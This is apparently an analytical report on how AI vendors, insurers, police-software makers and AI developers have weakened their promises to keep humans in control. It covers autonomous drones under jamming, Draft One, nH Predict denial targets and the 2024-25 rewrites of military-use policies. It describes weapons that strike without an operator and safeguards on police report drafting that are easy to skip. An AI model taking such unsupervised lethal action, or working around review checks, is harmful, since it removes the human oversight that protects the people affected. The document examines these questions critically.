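The companies have a serious argument for weapons that can finish a mission alone. Tseng (2026), in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, says the war in Ukraine forced Shield AI to design systems that don't depend on any connection, because Russian forces jam GPS constantly and interfere with communications. He thinks much of what Taiwan is buying will "simply fail when China turns off GPS and communications", including any system that needs a person on a live video or control link.

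If he is right, jamming blocks supervision as well as approval, because a command to stop travels over the same link as permission to fire. A promise to keep a human on the loop therefore doesn't solve the problem. Either a person decides before the link fails, or the weapon aborts the attack when the link fails, or its software decides whether to fire.

Deciding beforehand mostly works for targets that stay put, but for mobile ones a partial solution is to decide as late as possible. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones, in an operation it called Spiderweb. Just Security reports that operators picked the final targets on their screens, and that each drone carried enough AI to correct its course over the last part of the flight and strike if it then lost the signal.

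Communication links are also not always as fragile as the argument assumes. Some LUCAS drones carry small satellite terminals, and Newdick explains that a few of these drones can relay signals for a whole swarm, letting an operator control it from almost anywhere in the world. The link would fail against an enemy who can jam or destroy the satellites. Human control is therefore impossible in some fights against well-equipped armies, but not in drone warfare in general.

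Carlson makes a subtler case for onboard judgement. An ordinary guided bomb goes to its coordinates whatever is there. A more capable weapon could be told to strike a place only if it confirms an enemy military vehicle there, and otherwise to abort. He compares refusing such software to taking the laser guidance off a missile and making the pilot do all the aiming. The argument holds for a weapon that can only cancel an attack, because it takes no control away from the person who ordered the strike. But software that can confirm a vehicle in one place can also search for vehicles elsewhere, and a customer may want it to.

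Another argument for reducing human control is speed. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation builds humanlike robots that can carry weapons, wants people to do less when a robot has under a minute to act and could save lives. Air defences such as Aegis already operate without human approval because they must react quickly. Directing many drones at once also leaves an operator less time for each decision. If 20 drones reach their targets within the same minute, he has three seconds for each.

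The argument is strongest in defence, where the enemy chooses the moment and the target is usually a missile or a drone. Even people who want legal limits accept much of it. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require human oversight of AI weapons but exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An attacker usually has more choice about timing, and can send fewer drones at once or give the swarm several operators, though the attack will then cost more.

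Critics reply that the software is least trustworthy in the conditions in which it would act alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will make errors with high confidence in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably detect them in time. If a weapon works without a radio link, an enemy that can no longer jam the operator will try to fool the algorithm with false data and disguised targets. Ryan Gariepy, who founded the Canadian robot maker Clearpath, expresses his doubt by asking people whether they would let a robot manage all their email.

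The group also argues that supervision "on the loop" turns into rubber-stamping when people have little time and tend to trust the machine. It means this as a warning, but companies could also use it to argue that if the supervisor adds almost nothing, an army loses little by removing her. The critics must therefore also argue that armies should slow down or hold back, which is harder to ask of a country that thinks its enemy will do neither. Russia has reportedly already used a drone, the V2U, that can find and attack targets without an operator.

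Another defence of autonomy is that someone is always responsible. Michael Horowitz, a defence official in the Biden administration, told Duncan that a commander would first have to decide to attack and get lawyers to approve it. He argued that the last human decision might come earlier than it does now, but that under Pentagon policy human responsibility "never goes away". Investigators would then know who was responsible for a bad strike. But the commander may never have seen the target, and most people who hear a company promise that a human decides probably imagine that the person has seen it.

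António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in August 2026 that some decisions "must remain forever human", above all the taking of a life. American diplomats at the UN argued that year that human judgement in war is itself often flawed, and they opposed any standard that might stigmatise new technology. More testing could show Gariepy whether the machines have become reliable enough, but it would not resolve Guterres's objection, which applies however good the software becomes. To satisfy him, a company would have to promise that a person will look at each human target before its weapon strikes, even if that makes the weapon worse. None of these three companies has clearly put that promise in writing.

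Bajak reported in November 2023, in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that few scientists, industry experts or Pentagon officials disputed that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. According to Just Security, by the summer of 2026 nobody had reported that the US military was fielding such weapons for offensive use, but the Pentagon had not directly denied it.

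## 2013 to 2026: police, insurance and office software

Drone makers can argue that a jammed radio or an incoming missile leaves no time to ask a person. A police officer writing up a traffic stop does have time, as does an insurer deciding how long to pay for a nursing home. If sellers loosen human control in these markets too, there must be another reason. The software may have become good enough to work alone, customers may save money when people check less, or somebody may be worried about who gets the blame for a mistake.

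### Draft One

In April 2024 Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, began selling Draft One, a program that uses a variant of ChatGPT to write police reports from body camera audio. It does not process the video, so the officer has to add anything that nobody mentioned aloud, such as a suspect reaching for his pocket.

EFF, a digital rights group, worked out how officers use Draft One from manuals, police emails and other public records, and published its findings in July 2025. The officer picks a recording, and the program drafts a narrative with bracketed gaps for missing details. She is supposed to fill the gaps and correct any mistakes. She then signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that she has reviewed and edited it to match her own recollection. She pastes the text into her report, and the draft disappears when she closes the window.

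Several features are there to make her check the draft, but most of them are easy to avoid:

| Safeguard | What it asks of the officer | How she or her department can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed gaps | Fill in missing details | She can delete the brackets and add nothing |
| Signed statement | Confirm that she has reviewed the draft | She can sign without reading |
| Minor incidents only | Write reports on arrests and felonies herself | The department can lift this limit, which was the default at launch |
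| Planted errors | Find and remove obviously false sentences | The department can leave the feature off |
| Disclosure in the report | Tell readers that AI drafted it | The department can leave it out, unless state law requires it |

Draft One always produces the gaps, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024). Police departments decide most other aspects of its use. The Associated Press reported in August 2024 that Oklahoma City allowed the program only for minor incidents without an arrest, while Lafayette, Indiana, allowed it for any kind of case.

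The planted errors come closest to testing whether officers check the drafts, but an obviously false sentence only catches an officer who has barely looked. The mistakes that matter in court are plausible ones. EFF gives the example of a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening, which the software might report as agreement or even a confession. The ACLU points out that garbled audio can also cause errors before the language model starts writing. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, the program labels recordings with poor sound "File not recommended", which at least warns the officer.

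Safeguards can also fail because of software bugs. Axon told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

Draft One does not save its first draft or any later version. The department's logs show that an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but not what she edited. If a defence lawyer later asks which sentences the officer wrote, the only source is the officer's memory. Even finding the reports written with Draft One can be difficult. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months by searching for the disclosure line it requires, but Lafayette could not produce a list. Axon tracks which reports used the program, and it exported that information for Frederick after first saying there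 was no easy way to find those reports.

Axon deliberately designed the program this way. Its senior product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody makes an officer keep every version she types. The comparison is weak because a word processor doesn't propose an account of what happened. A more reasonable defense is that a lawyer can check the finished report against the body-camera recording. But the lawyer still can't tell whether the officer caught the software's mistakes, so nobody can say how well the human review works.

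Liability explains this choice much better than capability or cost, since saving a text file is easy and cheap. The product manager also gave the reason himself.

Departments buy Draft One to save time, and the results so far are mixed. Careful checking takes time, so very large reported savings may come from officers typing less or from their spending less time reading the drafts, and the logs don't show which.

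Legislators have begun to require some of the missing records. EFF reports that Utah passed a law in 2025 requiring a disclaimer on AI-written reports and requiring officers to certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy. California also required disclosure, and it told departments to keep the first draft. While the California bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply because Axon had designed it not to keep drafts.

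Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refused to accept any police narrative written with AI. They said they hoped such reports would become reliable "in the near future", so their refusal was based on the current limits of AI.

### Amazon's advice on Rekognition

Amazon had earlier relied mostly on advice to keep people in charge of its face-recognition software, Rekognition. The software compares a photograph with a collection of others and gives each possible match a similarity score. The customer sets the score below which the software reports no match, and the default was 80 per cent.

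In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-recognition software, at its default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that 80 per cent was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs and chairs but not for police work, for which it first suggested at least 95 per cent, then 99. It added that police forces almost always used the results to narrow down the possible matches for a human to judge. In February 2019 it published guidelines asking for both a 99 per cent threshold and human review when police used the software to identify somebody.

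Customers could ignore this advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in January 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. The Washington Post later reported that the office's deputies saw five possible matches for every search, however weak the matches were, but not their scores. The office relied on its investigators to examine the matches before acting on them.

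Human review can't fully replace a threshold, because the threshold removes weak matches before anybody sees them. Without one, a deputy gets five faces that look somewhat like the suspect even when the suspect isn't in the collection. He has to reject all five, which is harder than confirming or rejecting a single strong match.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison for a year. In May 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. The suspension covers criminal investigations but not searches for missing people. Amazon's service terms also require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before anybody acts on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties.

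Amazon's rules grew stricter while face recognition was becoming more accurate. If capability were driving the change, one would expect the rules to have loosened. Public anger and the fear of blame for a wrongful arrest fit the timing much better. Amazon also lost little revenue by giving up police customers, since Washington County had been paying only a few dollars a month.

### nH Predict, "a guide"

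Health insurers have far more money at stake in the outcome of a human check. NaviHealth manages patients' care after hospital stays for insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its founder, Tom Scully, a former head of Medicare, bought a small analytics firm for $6 million because he liked its algorithm. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal worth $2.5 billion, according to Ross and Herman's (2023) investigation of the company for the health news site STAT.

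The algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home and gives a target discharge date. NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that the tool served "as a guide" for families and care providers and did not make coverage decisions. A spokesman said its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Meanwhile, naviHealth's website advertised how much money the company saved health plans.

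The company's fullest account of who decides what is in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For a patient already in a nursing home, it describes these steps:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, follows the patient's stay. She can use nH Predict to help choose the dates on which she will review whether the patient still needs to be there.
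2. On each date she collects the patient's records. She may approve more days but may not refuse them.
3. If she can't establish that the stay is still medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director reviews the case under Medicare's criteria and decides whether to keep paying.

Every denial has a human in the loop, and the company says its medical directors do not rely on the prediction. It employs about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

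But the prediction can affect a denial even if nobody treats it as a decision, because it helps determine when someone reviews whether the patient should leave. A patient reviewed on day 16 can lose her coverage on day 17, which couldn't happen if the review came on day 30. The predicted date also matters more to a coordinator whose employer judges her by it.

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that naviHealth did so. In 2022 it set coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm predicted, and in 2023 it cut this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to all of a coordinator's patients combined, so ten patients predicted to stay 100 days in total could stay 101. For a single patient predicted to stay 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours.

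Three former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing it and partly for filing documents late. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use a tool to deny care or give staff incentives to deny it. It also said the target was one of several measures and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients.

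The documents are stronger evidence than the memories of three former employees, and the company did not deny that the target existed. Its reply could be true without addressing the complaint, because physicians make every denial even if a target pushes coordinators, who cannot deny care themselves, to refer more patients to them.

In at least one case, the physician took the prediction into account. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in arguing that she no longer qualified, and her insurer issued its denial two days later. Her coverage ended on the 17th day, although she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own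 naviHealth, so her case is only indirect evidence of how UnitedHealth's physicians work.

### The Senate's denial figures

In October 2024 the Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee published figures that insurers do not have to report. U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) gives these shares of requests that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, initially denied:

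| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All facilities for care after hospital | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The ninefold rise for nursing facilities does not measure the effect of nH Predict, because it concerns requests to admit patients and the algorithm is best known for predicting how long they will stay. However, a 2022 internal presentation described coordinators using it to choose where patients should go. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the algorithm did not decide admissions and that the presentation was wrong if it suggested otherwise.

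The timing is also somewhat unclear. The subcommittee calls 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare, but UnitedHealth Group says in its court filing naviHealth started some of this work in July 2019.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found more direct evidence about another program. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. According to the minutes of a company committee, handling became faster and denials increased. The minutes give the reason for the extra denials as grounds for denial that the original reviews had missed. This may well be true, and would mean that the software made reviewers more thorough. To know whether it also made them more accurate, the company would have had to check whether the faster reviews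 missed evidence in the patients' favour.

Insurers often say that software may approve a request but only a person may deny it. This protects patients from a fully automated refusal and suits the insurer's finances. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model for approving hospital and nursing-home admissions at two settings. For Medicare Advantage patients, the setting that maximised savings gained the company about $3.6 million, while the one that maximised automatic approvals lost it more than $400,000. The second setting approved more requests that staff thought they should deny, which CVS's documents called mistakes. When denials save money, an insurer has good reason to keep people reviewing the cases they are likely to deny.

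Humana, another large insurer, wrote human control into its policies. It preferred to read "AI" as "augmented intelligence" because it wanted to "put humans in the loop for purposes of decision-making". Humana also noted in the policies that some contractors might use artificial intelligence, and naviHealth was one of its contractors. The subcommittee suspected that contractors had more freedom to leave people out of decisions, but did not show that any had.

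Humana's own reviewers became stricter. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of care after a hospital stay, rose 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022. In late 2021, Humana held training sessions for its reviewers that stressed the high cost of these hospitals. Part of the rise was a return to normal after Humana relaxed its rules during the pandemic, and the 2022 rate was only 7 per cent above the 2019 rate. The subcommittee could not tell how much software contributed, since an insurer can also raise its denial rate by changing what it tells its staff.

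### A promise that patients could sue over

In November 2023 patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Social media posts about the lawsuit often say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this figure comes from the complaint and covers only denials that patients challenged. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely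 to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90 per cent. But if these figures are right, appeals corrected very few of the mistakes.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), is whether the company complied with that statement. This promise of human control has gone further in court than any other in these markets because UnitedHealth put it in a contract with the people it affects.

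The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators, and what its internal AI review board wrote about the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

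No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The wording of the plan documents may still help the company. Arguably, a physician who agrees with every referral after a brief look has made the decision, and so has the analyst who approves a target every two seconds. The good-faith claim may let the families argue that such a review isn't what UnitedHealth promised.

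Cost best explains the targets. Ross and Herman estimate that shorter nursing-home stays save UnitedHealth several hundred million dollars a year. Improvement in the AI is a poor explanation, since naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the accuracy of its predicted discharge dates.

Fear of liability may explain a later retreat by UnitedHealth, which says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of their admission reviews since May 2023. The Senate inquiry began that month, one month after new Medicare rules appeared and two months after STAT's first article. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny prompted the change but doesn't prove it. In 2024 the company changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

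### IBM and "augment, not replace"

IBM made one of the earliest promises in office software to keep humans in charge. In January 2017, its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, announced a set of AI principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She said that AI would augment human intelligence, not replace it (SiliconANGLE, 2017), and that "the human needs to remain in control of the system" (TechRepublic, *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*).

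The written principles have since changed:

| | January 2017 | Later version from Rometty's time, which ended in April 2020 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | "to augment human intelligence" | "to augment – not replace – human intelligence" | "to augment, not replace, human intelligence" |
| Human control | Systems "will and should remain within human control" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
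| Independence | Systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

IBM's 2017 text gave both kinds of reason for keeping people in charge. IBM used "will" to make a prediction about the technology and "should" to make a judgement that would hold even if the prediction failed. It also wrote that its position rested "not only on principle but also on science".

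IBM later reworded this promise into one that is harder to check, adding "not replace" to the written text but leaving out the sentence about control. An outsider could have tested that sentence by asking whether a person could stop a given system, whereas almost any useful program augments human intelligence in some sense.

New AI abilities can't explain that change, because IBM had dropped the sentence by early 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out and well before companies began selling AI agents. IBM may only have been tidying the text, since it had turned a short statement about AI into a longer document about handling customers' data.

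Cost explains more of what IBM did next. In May 2023 Rometty's successor, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would pause or slow hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do. He thought AI and automation could replace about 30 per cent of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. That month IBM also announced watsonx, a platform for customers to build their own AI systems. Two years later Krishna said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources staff, but that total employment had risen because IBM had hired more programmers and salespeople.

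IBM can argue that this is consistent with its principle, which is about human intelligence, not jobs. Its principles also oppose taxes on automation and call for more training, so IBM evidently expected work to change. The argument is reasonable for the company as a whole, but it would mean little to a clerk who had lost their job.

### Microsoft's copilots become agents

Microsoft changed its language more openly. In 2021 its subsidiary GitHub introduced Copilot, a tool that suggested code to programmers, and Microsoft later gave the name to a family of products. The name implied that the user was the pilot. When Microsoft announced a Copilot for Word, Excel and Outlook in March 2023, it told users that they were "always in control" and would decide what to "keep, modify or discard". The product worked that way, since an email it drafted stayed a draft until somebody sent it.

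Over the next three years Microsoft described a steadily smaller role for the user:

| Date | What Microsoft announced | What it left to people | A new AI model from about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Copilot for its office programs | Asking for each piece of work and judging the result | OpenAI's GPT-4, two days earlier |
| May 2024 | Tools for building copilots that act when something happens, such as an email arriving | Setting them up and helping when they get stuck | OpenAI's GPT-4o, a week earlier |
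| October 2024 | "Autonomous agents" for sales, finance and customer service | Setting limits and monitoring | OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason in steps, a month earlier |
| April 2025 | A vision of companies that are "human-led" and "agent-operated" | Giving direction and checking in as needed | OpenAI's o3, a week earlier |
| November 2025 | Agent 365, a system for managing large numbers of agents | Overseeing the agents as a group | OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the same month |

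The dates fit an explanation based on capability, but less closely than the table suggests. AI companies released new models so often in 2024 and 2025 that almost any announcement would have fallen close to a release. Microsoft also worked closely with OpenAI and could plan products before the public saw the models. The work the products had to do is better evidence. In early 2023 the models often went wrong partway through tasks with many steps, so a tool that acted without anybody checking each result would have been hard to sell. The promise that users would judge every draft matched what the software could do at the time, but Microsoft did not say it would keep that arrangement once the software improved.

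Microsoft also had a financial reason to change. It charged $30 a month for each employee who used its office Copilot, so its income depended on how many people a customer employed. It charges for many agents by how much work they do, so it can earn money from an agent that handles invoices overnight with no employee at a screen.

Liability would have been a reason to go more slowly, since an agent that sends a payment can do more harm than one that drafts a letter. Microsoft dealt with this partly by letting businesses that build agents decide whether an agent must ask before it uses a particular tool. The customer now decides whether to keep the promise that the user is always in control, much as the drone makers left the approval setting to the mission planner.

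"Human-led" could describe very different amounts of supervision. If an employee oversees 30 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, she has six seconds to check each action. In practice she would check a few and let the rest go through, which puts her on the loop at best. This hardly matters for a calendar invitation, which anyone can correct later. A refused refund or a payment to the wrong supplier is harder to put right, and the company using the agents decides whether a person has to approve such actions.

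## 2024 and 2025: AI developers rewrite their military rules

At the start of 2024, the companies developing the most capable AI models still limited military use. OpenAI and Meta banned it, and Google kept its 2018 pledge not to build weapons. Anthropic barred customers from using its model Claude to design or use weapons. By early February 2025, all four had loosened these rules.

How carefully a soldier must check an AI model's answers becomes very important once the model's developer accepts military work, but only Google promises human oversight in its new text.

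| Company and date | Earlier rule | What changed | Human oversight in the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Deleted the military ban; users may not harm anyone, for example by developing or using weapons | Not mentioned in this rule |
| Anthropic, by June 2024 | The same usage policy for every customer | Kept the policy, but let selected agencies use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" | Not mentioned |
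| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" or espionage | Kept the ban, but exempted defence agencies and contractors in the US and four allied countries | Not mentioned; responsible use left to the countries deploying the model |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Deleted its list of applications it would not pursue | "appropriate human oversight" |

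### OpenAI's "more readable" policy

OpenAI changed its usage policy on 10 January 2024 without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable", partly because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. The timing partly supports this explanation, since OpenAI opened a store for those custom chatbots on the day it changed the policy, according to OODA Loop. But "military and warfare" was already short and clear, so readability can't explain why OpenAI removed it.

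OpenAI later gave a more convincing reason. Army Technology quotes a spokesperson saying the company was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. The spokesperson said it was "not clear" whether the old policy allowed this. OpenAI apparently changed the rule to fit work it had already begun.

The new rule is narrower than the old one. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone still allows other kinds of support for military operations. For example, a model that summarises intelligence about a village can help an officer choose which building to strike, though few people would call the model a weapon. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. It is hard to know how much the deletion changed in practice, because OpenAI had declined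 in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the old ban.

### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic left its general policy in place and wrote exceptions into contracts with selected government agencies. It said the exceptions would enable "beneficial uses", such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, or designing or using weapons.

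The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 on Anthropic's own risk scale. This limit was unusual because it would have excluded more dangerous models until the company made a new decision. But Anthropic said the limit applied "at present", so the company could change it at any time.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. They said this would help officials make better-informed decisions in urgent situations "while preserving their decision-making authorities". That phrase is the closest Anthropic's 2024 announcements came to promising human control, but it is a weak promise, because an official who approves whatever Claude recommends still has the authority to decide. In the same press release, Palantir's Shyam Sankar praised an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut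 an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours, and said Palantir was now giving the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage".

Anthropic widened its exceptions. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that had fewer restrictions than the civilian one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). By January 2026 the rules for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A lawful military hack may not have counted as "malicious" under the 2024 rules, but the agencies could clearly do more than before. The rules prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans throughout this period.

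Meta also kept its ban on military use but made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. NDTV reports that the company's acceptable use policy still forbade military uses of Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, when Meta gave them access. The 14 partners Meta named included Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Another, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities".

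Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He wrote that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models, and that the world would be better off building on American ones. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for deploying it ethically and lawfully. Meta therefore narrowed its ban and left the question of human control to its customers.

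Meta can't see or stop forbidden uses of Llama when people download the model and run it on their own computers. A hostile army could therefore ignore the ban on military use, which mostly restrained organisations that worried about breaking a licence. American defence contractors were probably high among them, so lifting the ban for contractors removed much of its practical effect.

### Google deletes its list

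Google's change went furthest because it removed a refusal that had applied to every customer. On 4 February 2025, it took down the section called "AI applications we will not pursue". Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the removal in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, using screenshots of the old page. The blog post accompanying the new principles did not mention the deleted promises, according to Fortune (2025).

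In 2018 Google promised "appropriate human direction and control". It replaced this with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Directing a system means telling it what to do, but overseeing it may only mean watching and stepping in when it goes wrong, so the new wording would suit a human on the loop better than the old wording did.

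Google used to rule out technologies whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It now says its oversight is meant to align its AI with those principles, and with "user goals" and social responsibility. If the user is an army, its goals may be the ones the old list excluded. Google has dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and reworded its promise of human control. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to the company that the blog post accompanying the new rules offered only "vague language" about pursuing AI responsibly.

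Google gave two reasons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. The first reason doesn't explain much, because the weapons pledge had never depended on AI performing poorly. The competition argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A democracy whose best developers refuse to arm it may lose to a rival whose developers don't refuse, but it is harder to see why a democracy would need surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

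### What the dates suggest

| Date | Change | New model at about that time | Customers, rivals and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI deletes its military ban | GPT-4 Turbo, two months earlier | OpenAI is already working with DARPA |
| June 2024 | Anthropic announces its exceptions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same month | Two older Claude models enter Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies |
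| 4 November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defence work | Llama 3.2, six weeks earlier | Meta names 14 partners; the US presidential election is the next day |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic and Palantir announce their arrangement | An improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two weeks earlier | Meta's announcement was three days earlier |
| 4 February 2025 | Google deletes its pledge | The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, two weeks earlier | President Trump took office two weeks earlier |

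Better models don't explain these changes well, because defense officials still had doubts about the technology when the companies made them. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said most AI products of this kind "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use two months later. In the autumn of 2024 the Marine Corps was still telling its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". A Pentagon task force that began studying generative AI in mid-2023 endorsed it only in December 2024, with extensive precautions. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules.

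Demand from government customers fits the dates much better. OpenAI already had a military partner, Anthropic was entering a marketplace for spy agencies, and Meta had a list of contractors ready to announce. Palazzolo wrote at the time, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, that OpenAI's change could open up the lucrative defence market. The link is less direct for Google, which won its large Pentagon award five months after it dropped the pledge. Improvement in the models still mattered indirectly, because nobody would have wanted to buy useless ones.

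The change of president can't have caused the whole shift, since OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules under President Biden. It may have affected Google's timing. DeepSeek's release also fits Google's stated worry about competition, but it came only two weeks before Google rewrote its principles, and a company would normally take longer than that.

Rivalry between the companies probably contributed too, but we can't use the dates to separate its effect from that of a shared customer. The best evidence for rivalry comes from a later report, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), which says some OpenAI employees wanted to supply the military to avoid giving an advantage to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

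### Scoring voluntary promises

Four policy changes are too few to show how well AI companies keep voluntary promises in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies, including Palantir, that had signed up to eight commitments the Biden administration negotiated from 2023 onwards. The paper grades the companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring scheme for each commitment.

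The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI came top with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company may score zero only because it kept its security measures private, which can be sensible. The scores therefore measure how much evidence companies published more than whether they kept their promises. Some commitments were also too vague to grade clearly, and a single round of scores can't show whether a promise weakened over time. For promises about human control, the larger problem is that the White House commitments did not restrict military use, so OpenAI could delete its ban on military work and still come first.

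### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025, and gave Anthropic, Google and xAI one each on 14 July. Each was worth up to $200 million. According to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. Even the full amount was about 2 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue. The companies probably cared more about the contracts that might follow, and OpenAI launched a government initiative on the same day as its award.

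The Pentagon wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" (CDAO, 2025). An agent can act on its plan before anyone has read it, unless someone has built in a pause for approval, so the terms of use matter more than for a chatbot.

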